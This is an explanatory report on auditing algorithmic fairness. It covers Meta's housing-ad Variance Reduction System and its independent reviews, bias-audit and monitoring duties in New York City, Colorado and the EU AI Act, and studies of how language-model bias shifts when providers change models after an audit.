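Meta knows the sex of users who have stated it, but does not record race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines how common a surname is in each group with where the group's members live. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the user's ZIP code. The odds that the user is Black are

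(0.4 / 0.6) × 3 = 2

or a probability of 67%. Meta assigns a user to a group if the probability exceeds 50%, so it would count this user as Black. A stricter threshold would make fewer mistakes but leave more users without an estimate.

Such mistakes can make an ad look more balanced than it is. Suppose two groups each make up half of the eligible audience, but one receives only 38% of the ad's impressions, a variance of 12%. If BISG puts a fifth of each group in the other one, that group's measured share is

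0.8 × 38% + 0.2 × 62% = 42.8%

The measured variance is 7.2%, and the ad passes the 10% limit.

Meta also adds random noise to its counts by race, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from the totals. The noise usually increases the variance, because variance adds up absolute differences. Random errors similarly inflated the fairness gaps that Ceross and Zhu studied.

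Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checked Meta's figures, measured the effect of noise on invented users and ads in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first of five reviews with that title. The share of ads within the 5% variance limit fell from 54.2% without noise to an average of 32.9% over 30 runs with noise. The drop was so large partly because nearly a third of the ads had a variance within one percentage point of the limit. For one ad, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% across the runs, although the underlying impressions were the same.

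Meta's true coverage could therefore be higher or lower than the reported figures. Imana and colleagues add that Meta has not published how much noise it uses, and that it could blame the noise for any discrepancy an outside researcher finds.

### What Guidehouse checked

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. For each ad with at least 300 impressions, Meta sent the firm the impressions by group in the eligible and actual audiences, and its own variance figures. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth review, reports these results for May to August 2024:

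| Ads | Group | Variance limit | Required coverage | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| | Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| | Estimated race | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| | Estimated race | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| | Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| | Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| | Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

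Guidehouse recomputed the variance of every ad, then the coverage. Its figures matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point on all eight measures, as they did in the other four reviews. This shows that Meta calculated correctly from its impression counts, but not that the counts were right.

Guidehouse had no access to individual records, so it sent invented data through Meta's process and compared the output with its own calculations. These tests did more than simply recompute the formulas, which is how Imana and colleagues describe the firm's work, and they helped to uncover a fault. Meta measures the eligible audience from a sample of users and aims for 6,000 per sample. The third review, published in March 2024, reports that about a tenth of the samples in late 2023 had less than three quarters of the requested number. Meta replaced the software in January 2024. In the fourth review,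 Guidehouse found that Meta had left out some housing ads that also belonged to another category, such as credit. Meta still met the targets when the firm included these ads.

The firm's minimum sample size of 385 users is questionable. The firm considered it large enough because it gives a margin of error of five percentage points, but the settlement's stricter limit is also five points. Sampling error could therefore make a perfectly balanced ad fail or an unbalanced one pass. With 6,000 users, the margin is about 1.3 points. Few samples were as small as 385, so the effect on coverage was probably minor.

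### Coverage from 2023 to 2024

The targets rose twice before reaching their final level in September 2023. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the five reviews, including the second by Guidehouse in October 2023, give these figures (required coverage in brackets):

| Period | Race, 10% limit | Race, 5% limit | Sex, 10% limit | Sex, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to April 2023 | 77.2% (72.2%) | 56.7% (54.3%) | 89.7% (82.6%) | 81.6% (73.2%) |
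| May to August 2023 | 81.0% (76.1%) | 61.6% (57.5%) | 94.5% (87.2%) | 89.1% (79.1%) |
| September to December 2023 | 82.3% (81.0%) | 63.4% (61.0%) | 94.8% (91.7%) | 86.9% (84.5%) |
| January to April 2024 | 82.9% (81.0%) | 64.3% (61.0%) | 95.5% (91.7%) | 87.5% (84.5%) |
| May to August 2024 | 85.5% (81.0%) | 68.8% (61.0%) | 95.1% (91.7%) | 89.0% (84.5%) |

Coverage by race improved in every period. The first result at the 10% limit, 77.2%, met the target at the time but was almost four points below the final one. The margins were narrowest in late 2023, when coverage by race at the 10% limit for ads with at least 300 impressions was only 1.2 points above the target.

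In the same period, coverage by sex at the 5% limit fell from 89.1% to 86.9%. An alarm set to trigger on any change might have flagged this decline, but the decline did not depart from the declared goal.

The figures compare Meta's ad delivery with its targets, not with its delivery before VRS, so they do not show how much of the balance is due to VRS. Measuring that requires comparing ads with and without VRS.

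### What the settlement's terms permit

Imana and colleagues at Princeton University and the University of Southern California first examined the settlement's terms. They argue, for three reasons, that Meta could meet the targets without giving more people access to housing ads.

The first is that variance is based on impressions rather than people. If an ad is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each account for half of the impressions. If the eligible audience is also half men and half women, the variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman saw the ad.

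Imana and colleagues also object that coverage gives every ad the same weight, however many impressions it has. A target of 81% allows 19% of ads to exceed the limit, and Meta could let the largest ads be the ones that do. To estimate how much this matters, they analyzed 32,867 US political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% of the ads accounted for 78.9% of the impressions.

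The terms allow this, but there is no evidence that Meta has done it. In Guidehouse's figures, coverage is slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300. That is mildly reassuring, but ads with more impressions would have higher coverage anyway because chance affects them less, and the figures do not show the very largest campaigns separately.

Finally, Meta could level down, which means equalizing groups by showing an ad to fewer people in the better-served group without showing it to more people in the other. The targets don't require the total audience to stay the same size.

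Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by people reached and requiring coverage separately for small and large campaigns. They also want future regulation to address levelling down explicitly, for example by prohibiting VRS from reducing an ad's total impressions.

### The same ad with and without the system

To measure the effect of VRS, the researchers ran pairs of identical ads on Meta for 24 hours, with a budget of $20 each. They labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turns VRS on. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, because Meta may reject a real housing ad that lacks the housing label. The researchers ran separate tests for race and sex on each of the six ads, with three audiences per test, for a total of 36 pairs.

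The audiences came from North Carolina voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta tells advertisers where an ad's viewers live but not their race. For the race tests, the researchers included only Black voters from some areas and only white voters from the others, so that a viewer's location revealed their race.

The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without VRS, so there was less to improve.

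These figures depend on an estimate of the eligible audience, which outsiders cannot see. The researchers used the average audience of their VRS ads as the estimate, assuming that the system works as intended. This is partly circular, since the ads' audiences tend to be close to their own average. The experiment shows that VRS gave very different ads similar audiences, about 42% Black, but it cannot show whether that share matched the eligible audience.

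The more balanced ads reached fewer people. VRS reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. The hair product ad, which without VRS went disproportionately to Black users, gives the clearest picture of who lost out:

| Change in people reached with VRS | Black users | White users | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audience | −113 | +165 | −78 | −13 |
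| Second audience | −268 | −36 | −202 | −126 |
| Third audience | −221 | +41 | −121 | −2 |

The researchers count four of these six tests as levelling down because both groups lost viewers. In two of the four, men lost only 13 and 2 viewers, which could easily be chance. The second audience is the strongest example of levelling down. In the first audience, white users gained more than Black users lost.

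The two ads in each pair also went to different people, so that they would not compete with each other, and they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. The housing label might affect delivery in other ways too. Repeating the experiment across 36 pairs makes it less likely that such differences explain the whole result, but the exact percentages may not hold for larger campaigns or real housing ads.

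### Was the extra cost necessary?

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among four separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, this reached more people in each group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. They conclude that the loss of reach comes from Meta's design and could be avoided while still balancing delivery.

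Housing advertisers could not do this themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting by race or sex. The researchers suggest that Meta do it instead, using its race estimates. Each campaign would then explicitly select people by estimated race, which raises a legal problem similar to that of adjusting prison risk scores by race. VRS avoids such selection by keeping race out of the model that adjusts bids. Equal budgets also do not guarantee equal impressions. The researchers present the method as evidence that better designs exist, not as a finished solution.

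Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have replied publicly to the evaluation. When Meta (2023) launched the system, it said it aimed to make an ad's actual audience more closely reflect its eligible audience, and the experiments support that claim. Meta did not promise that more people would see the ads.

### Meeting the metric and reducing discrimination

The government had alleged that Meta's algorithms kept some people from seeing housing ads because of characteristics such as race and sex. Coverage measures only part of this. For example, variance combines all racial groups into one number, which can hide a severe loss for a small one. These invented ads have an eligible audience similar to the one in Guidehouse's test data:

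| Share of impressions | White | Black | Hispanic | Other | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible audience | 57% | 10% | 18% | 15% | |
| First ad | 62% | 5% | 18% | 15% | 5% |
| Second ad | 67% | 0% | 18% | 15% | 10% |

The first ad gives Black users half their share and meets the stricter limit. The second meets the 10% limit even though no Black user sees it. Variance also doesn't show which group an ad favours, so all of Meta's ads could favour the same group and still pass. Coverage figures cannot show whether this happens, but a separate figure for each group could.

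The eligible audience can itself be skewed. Advertisers can upload lists of people to target, as the researchers did for their own ads. If a landlord uploads a list of past tenants who are nearly all white, VRS will adjust delivery toward the list's racial makeup, and an ad that only white people see can have a variance close to zero.

The targets still appear to have had some effect. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as a housing ad, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users, compared with 60% to 65% without a label. Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads, where the settlement's targets do not apply. With either of those labels, the share was 55% to 60%, and the variance stayed above 10%. This was a single ad tested on three audiences, but it suggests that VRS does much less where Meta has no binding target.

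### After June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and there seems to be no public record of what happened then. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, last updated in November 2025, shows no filing after January 2023. The Justice Department last updated its case page in January 2025, and the latest review listed there covers a period ending in August 2024. Coverage for the last 22 months of the agreement therefore appears to be unpublished.

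It is also unclear whether VRS still runs. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a page for developers updated in May 2026, still requires advertisers to label housing ads and prevents them from choosing an audience by sex or using lookalike audiences. ConductAtlas (2026), which logs changes to Meta's help pages, recorded that the housing category still existed in September 2026. But the developer page does not mention VRS, and Meta introduced the labels in 2019, years before VRS, so they could remain even if Meta had turned VRS off.

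Repeating the paired ads would help to settle the question. At $20 per ad, all 36 pairs would cost $1,440.

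## Audit and monitoring duties in New York, Colorado and the European Union

The settlement with Meta set numerical targets for that company alone. Laws that cover every employer or software maker in a jurisdiction usually set no such targets, but require organisations to measure, record or disclose certain things at certain times. New York City's law on hiring tools hasn't changed since the city began enforcing it in 2023, while Colorado and the European Union both rewrote their rules in 2026.

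| | New York City, Local Law 144 | Colorado, 2024 act (never took effect) | Colorado, 2026 act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure or record | Selection rates by sex and race | Performance and risks of discrimination | Notices and explanations; no bias measurement | Performance and continued compliance |
| How often | Yearly | At deployment, then yearly | As decisions occur | Throughout the system's life |
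| Who does it | Independent auditor | Company that uses the system, or its contractor | Company that uses the system | Company that makes the system |
| What triggers a new review | A year has passed | A year has passed, or a substantial modification | A request from a person who was refused | A substantial modification |
| Largest fairness gap allowed | None set | None set | None set | None set |

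### New York's yearly bias audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or recommends candidates for jobs and promotions, if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Under the law and its regulations, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

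The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is

30% / 40% = 0.75

The impact ratio of 0.75 falls short of the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer can publish the result and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate could still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

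The auditor calculates the ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can show gaps that the separate ratios miss. Suppose a tool selects 40% of white men and Black women but 30% of white women and Black men, and the four groups are the same size. Selection rates are then 35% for both sexes and both races, so those impact ratios are all 1, but the ratio for white women and Black men is 0.75. Amsterdam's critics worried about this kind of gap. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so the smallest groups can go unmeasured.

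For tools that give scores, the regulations replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. This may not reveal a gap at the cut-off the employer actually uses. Suppose men's and women's scores are normally distributed with the same median, but the standard deviation of women's scores is a fifth smaller. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people above a score that 5% of men reach, about 2% of women reach it, and the ratio of selection rates is 0.4.

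The audits don't use outcome labels, so they can't measure accuracy. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls them "disparate impact" studies because they measure only one kind of bias, and only for race and gender, not age or disability.

A vendor could retrain its tool the day after an audit, and the employer would not need another audit for a year. The ratio can also change when different people apply, so *Fairness Drift* recommends timing audits according to changes in the market.

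### Few published audits and weak enforcement

*NYC AI Audit Law* reports that two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black could find only five companies that had posted audit results, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. *Null Compliance* describes a more systematic search, in which student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

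The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover their tools because recruiters make the real decisions. An outsider can't tell these cases from a violation, which is what the title means by "null compliance."

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. These ratios are a poor guide to hiring tools in general, because an employer with a worse result could have stopped using its tool or decided that the law did not apply.

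The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mostly on complaints and received two. One likely reason, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, is that only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city reached the right place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

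A low count of violations can thus result from weak investigation. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Recorded violations may well rise as a result, even if employers behave no worse. The fines are at most $1,500 per violation, which is small for a large employer unless it commits many violations.

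### Colorado's assessments, repealed before they began

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill (SB) 24-205, was broader. It applied to AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. A company that used one would have had to complete an impact assessment at deployment, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose and data, the performance metrics the company had chosen, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the company's plans for monitoring. The company would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

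No company ever had to do this. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April while a legal challenge was pending (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced the act and removed impact assessments, risk assessment programmes and the duty of reasonable care, among other requirements (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

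Colorado's new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state's Attorney General must write rules before the act takes effect. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. Companies will have to disclose their use of such tools. People who receive an adverse decision will be able to correct wrong personal data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the industries likely to use these tools are exempt.

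Two companies in Denver might use the same hiring tool, with an impact ratio of 0.75 for women. The first measures bias every quarter but has nobody to reconsider rejections, while the second has a good procedure for reconsidering them but has never measured bias. In early 2026 the first company would have been better prepared for Colorado's law, but from January 2027 the second will be, even though the tool and the gap have not changed.

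### What the EU requires after release

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and systems that are part of products already subject to outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. Before release, the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most systems for the listed uses do this without an outside body.

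The provider must then monitor the system for as long as it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires a written monitoring plan and a system that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses performance data. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the AI system still meets the act's requirements. Much of it will have to come from deployers, the organisations that use the system, because a vendor may not know, for example, which applicants an employer rejected.

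Article 72 does not specify which figures to calculate, how often, or what result should lead to a review. If a hiring tool's impact ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.75, the monitoring data would show the drop only if the provider had chosen to track selection rates by group. Article 20 requires a provider that finds a breach to fix, withdraw, disable or recall the system. But there is no numerical limit on fairness gaps, so the provider also has to decide whether 0.75 is a breach.

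### When an update counts as a new system

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. CERRE is a think tank whose corporate members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the work.

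Its main example is a shop chain that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the chain starts using the tool to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, that is probably a substantial modification. The chain then becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Other changes are harder to classify:

- The chain retrains the tool every so often on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift results between demographic groups.
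- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer version.

The second change, moving a cut-off, alters neither the code nor the training data, but it can change an impact ratio a great deal, as the bell curve example showed. In June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, was still preparing guidelines on where to draw the line.

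For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider planned for and documented in the first assessment. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write that assessment. A provider might allow for yearly retraining as long as every impact ratio stays above 0.8, a declared goal that an authority could check. A vaguer plan would give the provider more freedom but leave the authority less to check.

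If the applicants change but the tool stays the same, this does not count as a modification and no new assessment is required, however much the fairness gap changes. This was the situation in Cook County between reassessments. Detecting such a change depends on the monitoring under Article 72.

CERRE also describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The unchanged ward system may now perform worse because it was tested with the old risk estimates. Article 72 requires providers to analyse such interactions "where relevant", but each maker may see only its own part of the problem.

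### Incident reports and sensitive data

Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Post-Market Monitoring Guide* gives the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for widespread or especially severe incidents. Under the 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), some reports go to the Commission's AI Office instead, mainly those about systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model and systems inside very large online platforms.

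The act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. A fairness gap alone would not be enough, because somebody would have to establish that it broke the law. A provider that never measures the gap is unlikely to start that process.

Measuring bias may require data that European law otherwise restricts, such as people's ethnicity, religion or health. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, which lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The article extends this permission to deployers and to makers of other AI systems, but does not oblige them to look for bias.

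The conditions suit a single investigation better than continuous monitoring. The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. But a fairness gap can return, as Amsterdam's reweighted model suggests. To check again, the organisation would have to collect the data again and show that it still needs them. It also must not pass the data to other parties, which will make independent checks difficult. Outside auditors may have to rely on totals, as the journalists in Amsterdam did.

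### Dates, template and technical standards

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The EU did not postpone Articles 43 and 72, but they have little practical effect yet because it postponed the article that defines high-risk systems.

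If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the act's rules for such systems apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore use a hiring tool from 2027 for many years without the act's monitoring, provided nobody significantly redesigned it. This gives vendors a reason to avoid redesigning old models, whose fairness is likely to drift as the labour market changes.

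The Commission's template for monitoring plans is late too. The original law, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, required a binding template by 2 February 2026. The amendments replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, both due by 2 September 2027. If the Commission meets that deadline, providers of hiring tools will have three months to use the template before the rules apply.

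Technical standards are meant to turn the act's general language into specific steps. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that follows a standard gets a presumption of conformity once the Commission has accepted the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then assume the company meets the requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence that it does not.

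| Standard | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026, cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft; publication planned for May 2027 |

The dates for the first standard come from *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), by the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The dates for the drafts come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. Only one of these four standards has reached the Official Journal, and it covers how a company organises its work. It can help a provider show that it has a monitoring procedure, but it does not set a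 limit on the size of a fairness gap.

### A list of duties with dates

Since duties can change while the model stays the same, an organisation needs to track compliance separately from accuracy and fairness. It can do this with a list that gives each duty, the version of the law it comes from, the evidence that the organisation has met it, and the date on which that evidence lapses. Here is part of such a list, as of December 2026, for an invented company that makes a hiring tool, uses it in New York and Denver and plans to sell it in Europe:

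| Duty | Version | Evidence | Lapses or falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit, New York | Local Law 144, 2023 rules | Auditor's report, 10 March 2026 | 10 March 2027 |
| Published results, New York | Local Law 144, 2023 rules | Dated copy of web page | At the next audit |
| Impact assessment, Colorado | SB 24-205 | None needed | Repealed 14 May 2026 |
| Notice to applicants, Colorado | SB 26-189 | Notice ready | Due 1 January 2027; recheck against the Attorney General's rules |
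| Human review, Colorado | SB 26-189 | None | Due 1 January 2027 |
| Monitoring plan, EU | AI Act, as amended July 2026 | Draft | Due 2 December 2027; recheck against the Commission's guidance |

Compliance on any day can then be summarised as

share of duties met = duties in force with current evidence / duties in force

In December 2026 only the two New York duties are in force, and the company meets both. The two Colorado duties take effect on 1 January 2027, and the share of duties met drops to 3 / 4 = 75% because nobody has been appointed to review rejections. If the company also forgets the New York audit, the share falls to 50% in March. Both drops can happen without any change to the tool. The share treats a missing notice and a missing audit as equally serious, so managers should read the list of duties and use the number mainly as a warning.

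The company should keep repealed and superseded entries in its list. Colorado's new act generally applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Two people rejected on 30 December 2026 and 2 January 2027 may therefore have different rights, even if the same tool gave them the same score. Lists like this would also help with the uncertainty about what to monitor that Rao and colleagues found.

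These duties arguably reward paperwork. An employer in New York whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can meet every duty by publishing that number on time, while an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.95 is in breach if its audit is late. Companies may therefore spend money on documents that would be better spent on improving the tool. The EU's self-assessments and its first standard, which covers quality management, could have the same effect.

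Compliance records should not be treated as evidence of fairness, but dropping them would make matters worse. *Null Compliance* could count published audits only because the law required publication. Giving each record a lapse date also exposes unmet duties, such as the yearly review of the federal prison risk tool, last published in August 2024. For the EU monitoring plan, the company could require better evidence than a signed policy, such as the latest impact ratios, calculated from real applications by someone outside the team that built the tool. It could also set its own minimum ratio of 0.8 and mark the entry as failed whenever the ratio falls below that, even if the documents are in order.

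## Language models that change after they are audited

New York City treats a bias audit of a hiring tool as valid for a year. If the tool runs on a language model rented from a provider such as OpenAI or Google, the audit can become out of date much sooner, because the provider can change the model. The tool sends each application and the name of a model to the provider's API (application programming interface), which returns an answer from whichever version the provider is currently running under that name.

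*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it delivers the model, for example with new safety filters, default settings or hardware. In product drift, the provider replaces the model behind the name or removes it. Either can happen while the applicants stay the same, so a monitor that checks only for data drift in the applications would miss both.

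### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. On 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

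Much of this came from the format of the answers rather than the models' ability. The June version of GPT-4 had started putting formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of its programs passed the tests, compared with 52% in March. The code had improved, but the marks would have broken software that used the output directly.

The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* raised this objection to the first version of the study, which had not checked whether the code was correct and had asked only about primes. The essay tested 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. The figures above come from a later version of the study, in which half the numbers are composite. Even in that version, the March score does not necessarily reflect much ability, because about two thirds of the composites in the study's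 range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that answered "composite" to those and "prime" to everything else would score about 84%.

Chen and colleagues also found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between March and June. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% came from differences between the versions.

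### One investment task, repeated over 13 months

Facchini applied the same idea to fairness. Each model read a short pitch for a language-learning start-up and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Facchini used 36 names, three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three less prestigious ones (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each of the 216 combinations ran 25 times per test, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, for a total of 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

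The main measure is the elite premium, the extra amount that founders from elite universities receive on average. Facchini does not claim that the premium is unfair, and chose it because it was large enough to track. To compare models that invest very different sums, the paper uses Cohen's d:

d = difference between the two averages / standard deviation of the amounts

By September 2026, Google and Mistral had retired two of the four original models, and the company that hosted DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. The fourth was a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is supposed to stay fixed, but its elite premium had fallen from €16,950 (d = 0.47) to €12,966 (d = 0.37). Five weeks later d was 0.38, so the one-year change was about ten times the five-week change. Nearly all of the fall came from the US universities, where the premium for Harvard over Utah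 dropped from €29,269 to €17,629. A premium for French names over white American ones (d = 0.30) also disappeared.

A joint test of the nine effects that Facchini tracked, which also included gender and origin, shows that the overall pattern changed (p = 0.005). The evidence for a change in any single effect is weaker. Each test had 5,400 calls but only 36 names, and when the analysis treats names as the independent units, none of the nine changes is significant after correction for multiple testing. Facchini also developed the hypotheses after seeing these results. The prompts were identical to the byte, which rules out a change in the test. OpenAI may have changed how it served GPT-4.1 or swapped the model, but the two cannot be distinguished because the 2025 responses include no record of which model produced them.

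### When the provider replaces the model

Facchini also compared each original model with its successor.

| Provider | Original model | Elite premium | Successor | Elite premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | €12,966 (d = 0.37) | GPT-5.6 Sol | €24,987 (d = 0.34) |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 (d = 0.42) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 (d = 0.41) |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | €31,421 (d = 0.24) | V4 Pro | €75,055 (d = 0.77) |
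| Mistral | Large 2411 | €24,084 (d = 0.23) | Large 2512 | €19,691 (d = 0.51) |

Whether a premium grew can depend on the measure. Mistral's fell in euros, but its d more than doubled because the new model's amounts varied much less. OpenAI's nearly doubled in euros, while its d hardly changed. OpenAI's two models are the only pair Facchini tested on the same day, and the increase between them is not significant after correction. The other comparisons cannot separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of the year that passed between tests.

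With DeepSeek's successor, the premium among founders who received money shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the share of founders funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who tracked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported a large improvement.

The premium was positive in all 16 tests with this pitch. When six models judged six different pitches, it was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares the bias, although an audit provides evidence about only one model on one date, and suggests auditing a provider's successive models together.

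That may work for elite universities, but other biases have been less stable. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on paired job applications. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. Among newer models, the racial gap reversed, and the gender gap either favoured women or disappeared. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) likewise found that the favoured gender varied across ten recent models. An audit of older models would be a poor guide to racial or gender bias in the next one.

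### When an audit expires

Facchini proposes that an audit should expire when the model changes rather than after a fixed period. A retirement notice, a redirect to another model or a changed version code would trigger a new audit. Google announced in its changelog on 8 October 2026 that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so under this rule any audit of Gemini 3.7 Flash would have expired by that date.

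Providers rarely give a date for version drift. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company's infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. The elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from d = 0.71 to d = 0.88 within five weeks, although every response carried the same version name. Facchini cannot say whether the change was lasting, but there was no announcement to prompt anyone to check. Monitoring therefore needs regular measurements as well as event triggers.

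Frequent measurement can take a lot of work. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, adding a prefix such as "I am Hispanic" or "I am a Democrat" to some. All the models they analysed responded somewhat differently depending on the stated identity. GPT-4o's answers shifted on 2 October, when OpenAI pointed the name "GPT-4o" to a newer version. The answers of several Claude and GPT models also shifted on 3 September. The cause is unknown, but it may have been a change in the researchers' own software, because they switched to a new Perplexity model that day. The researchers averaged the identity comparisons over the whole period, so the results do not show whether gaps between groups grew or shrank.

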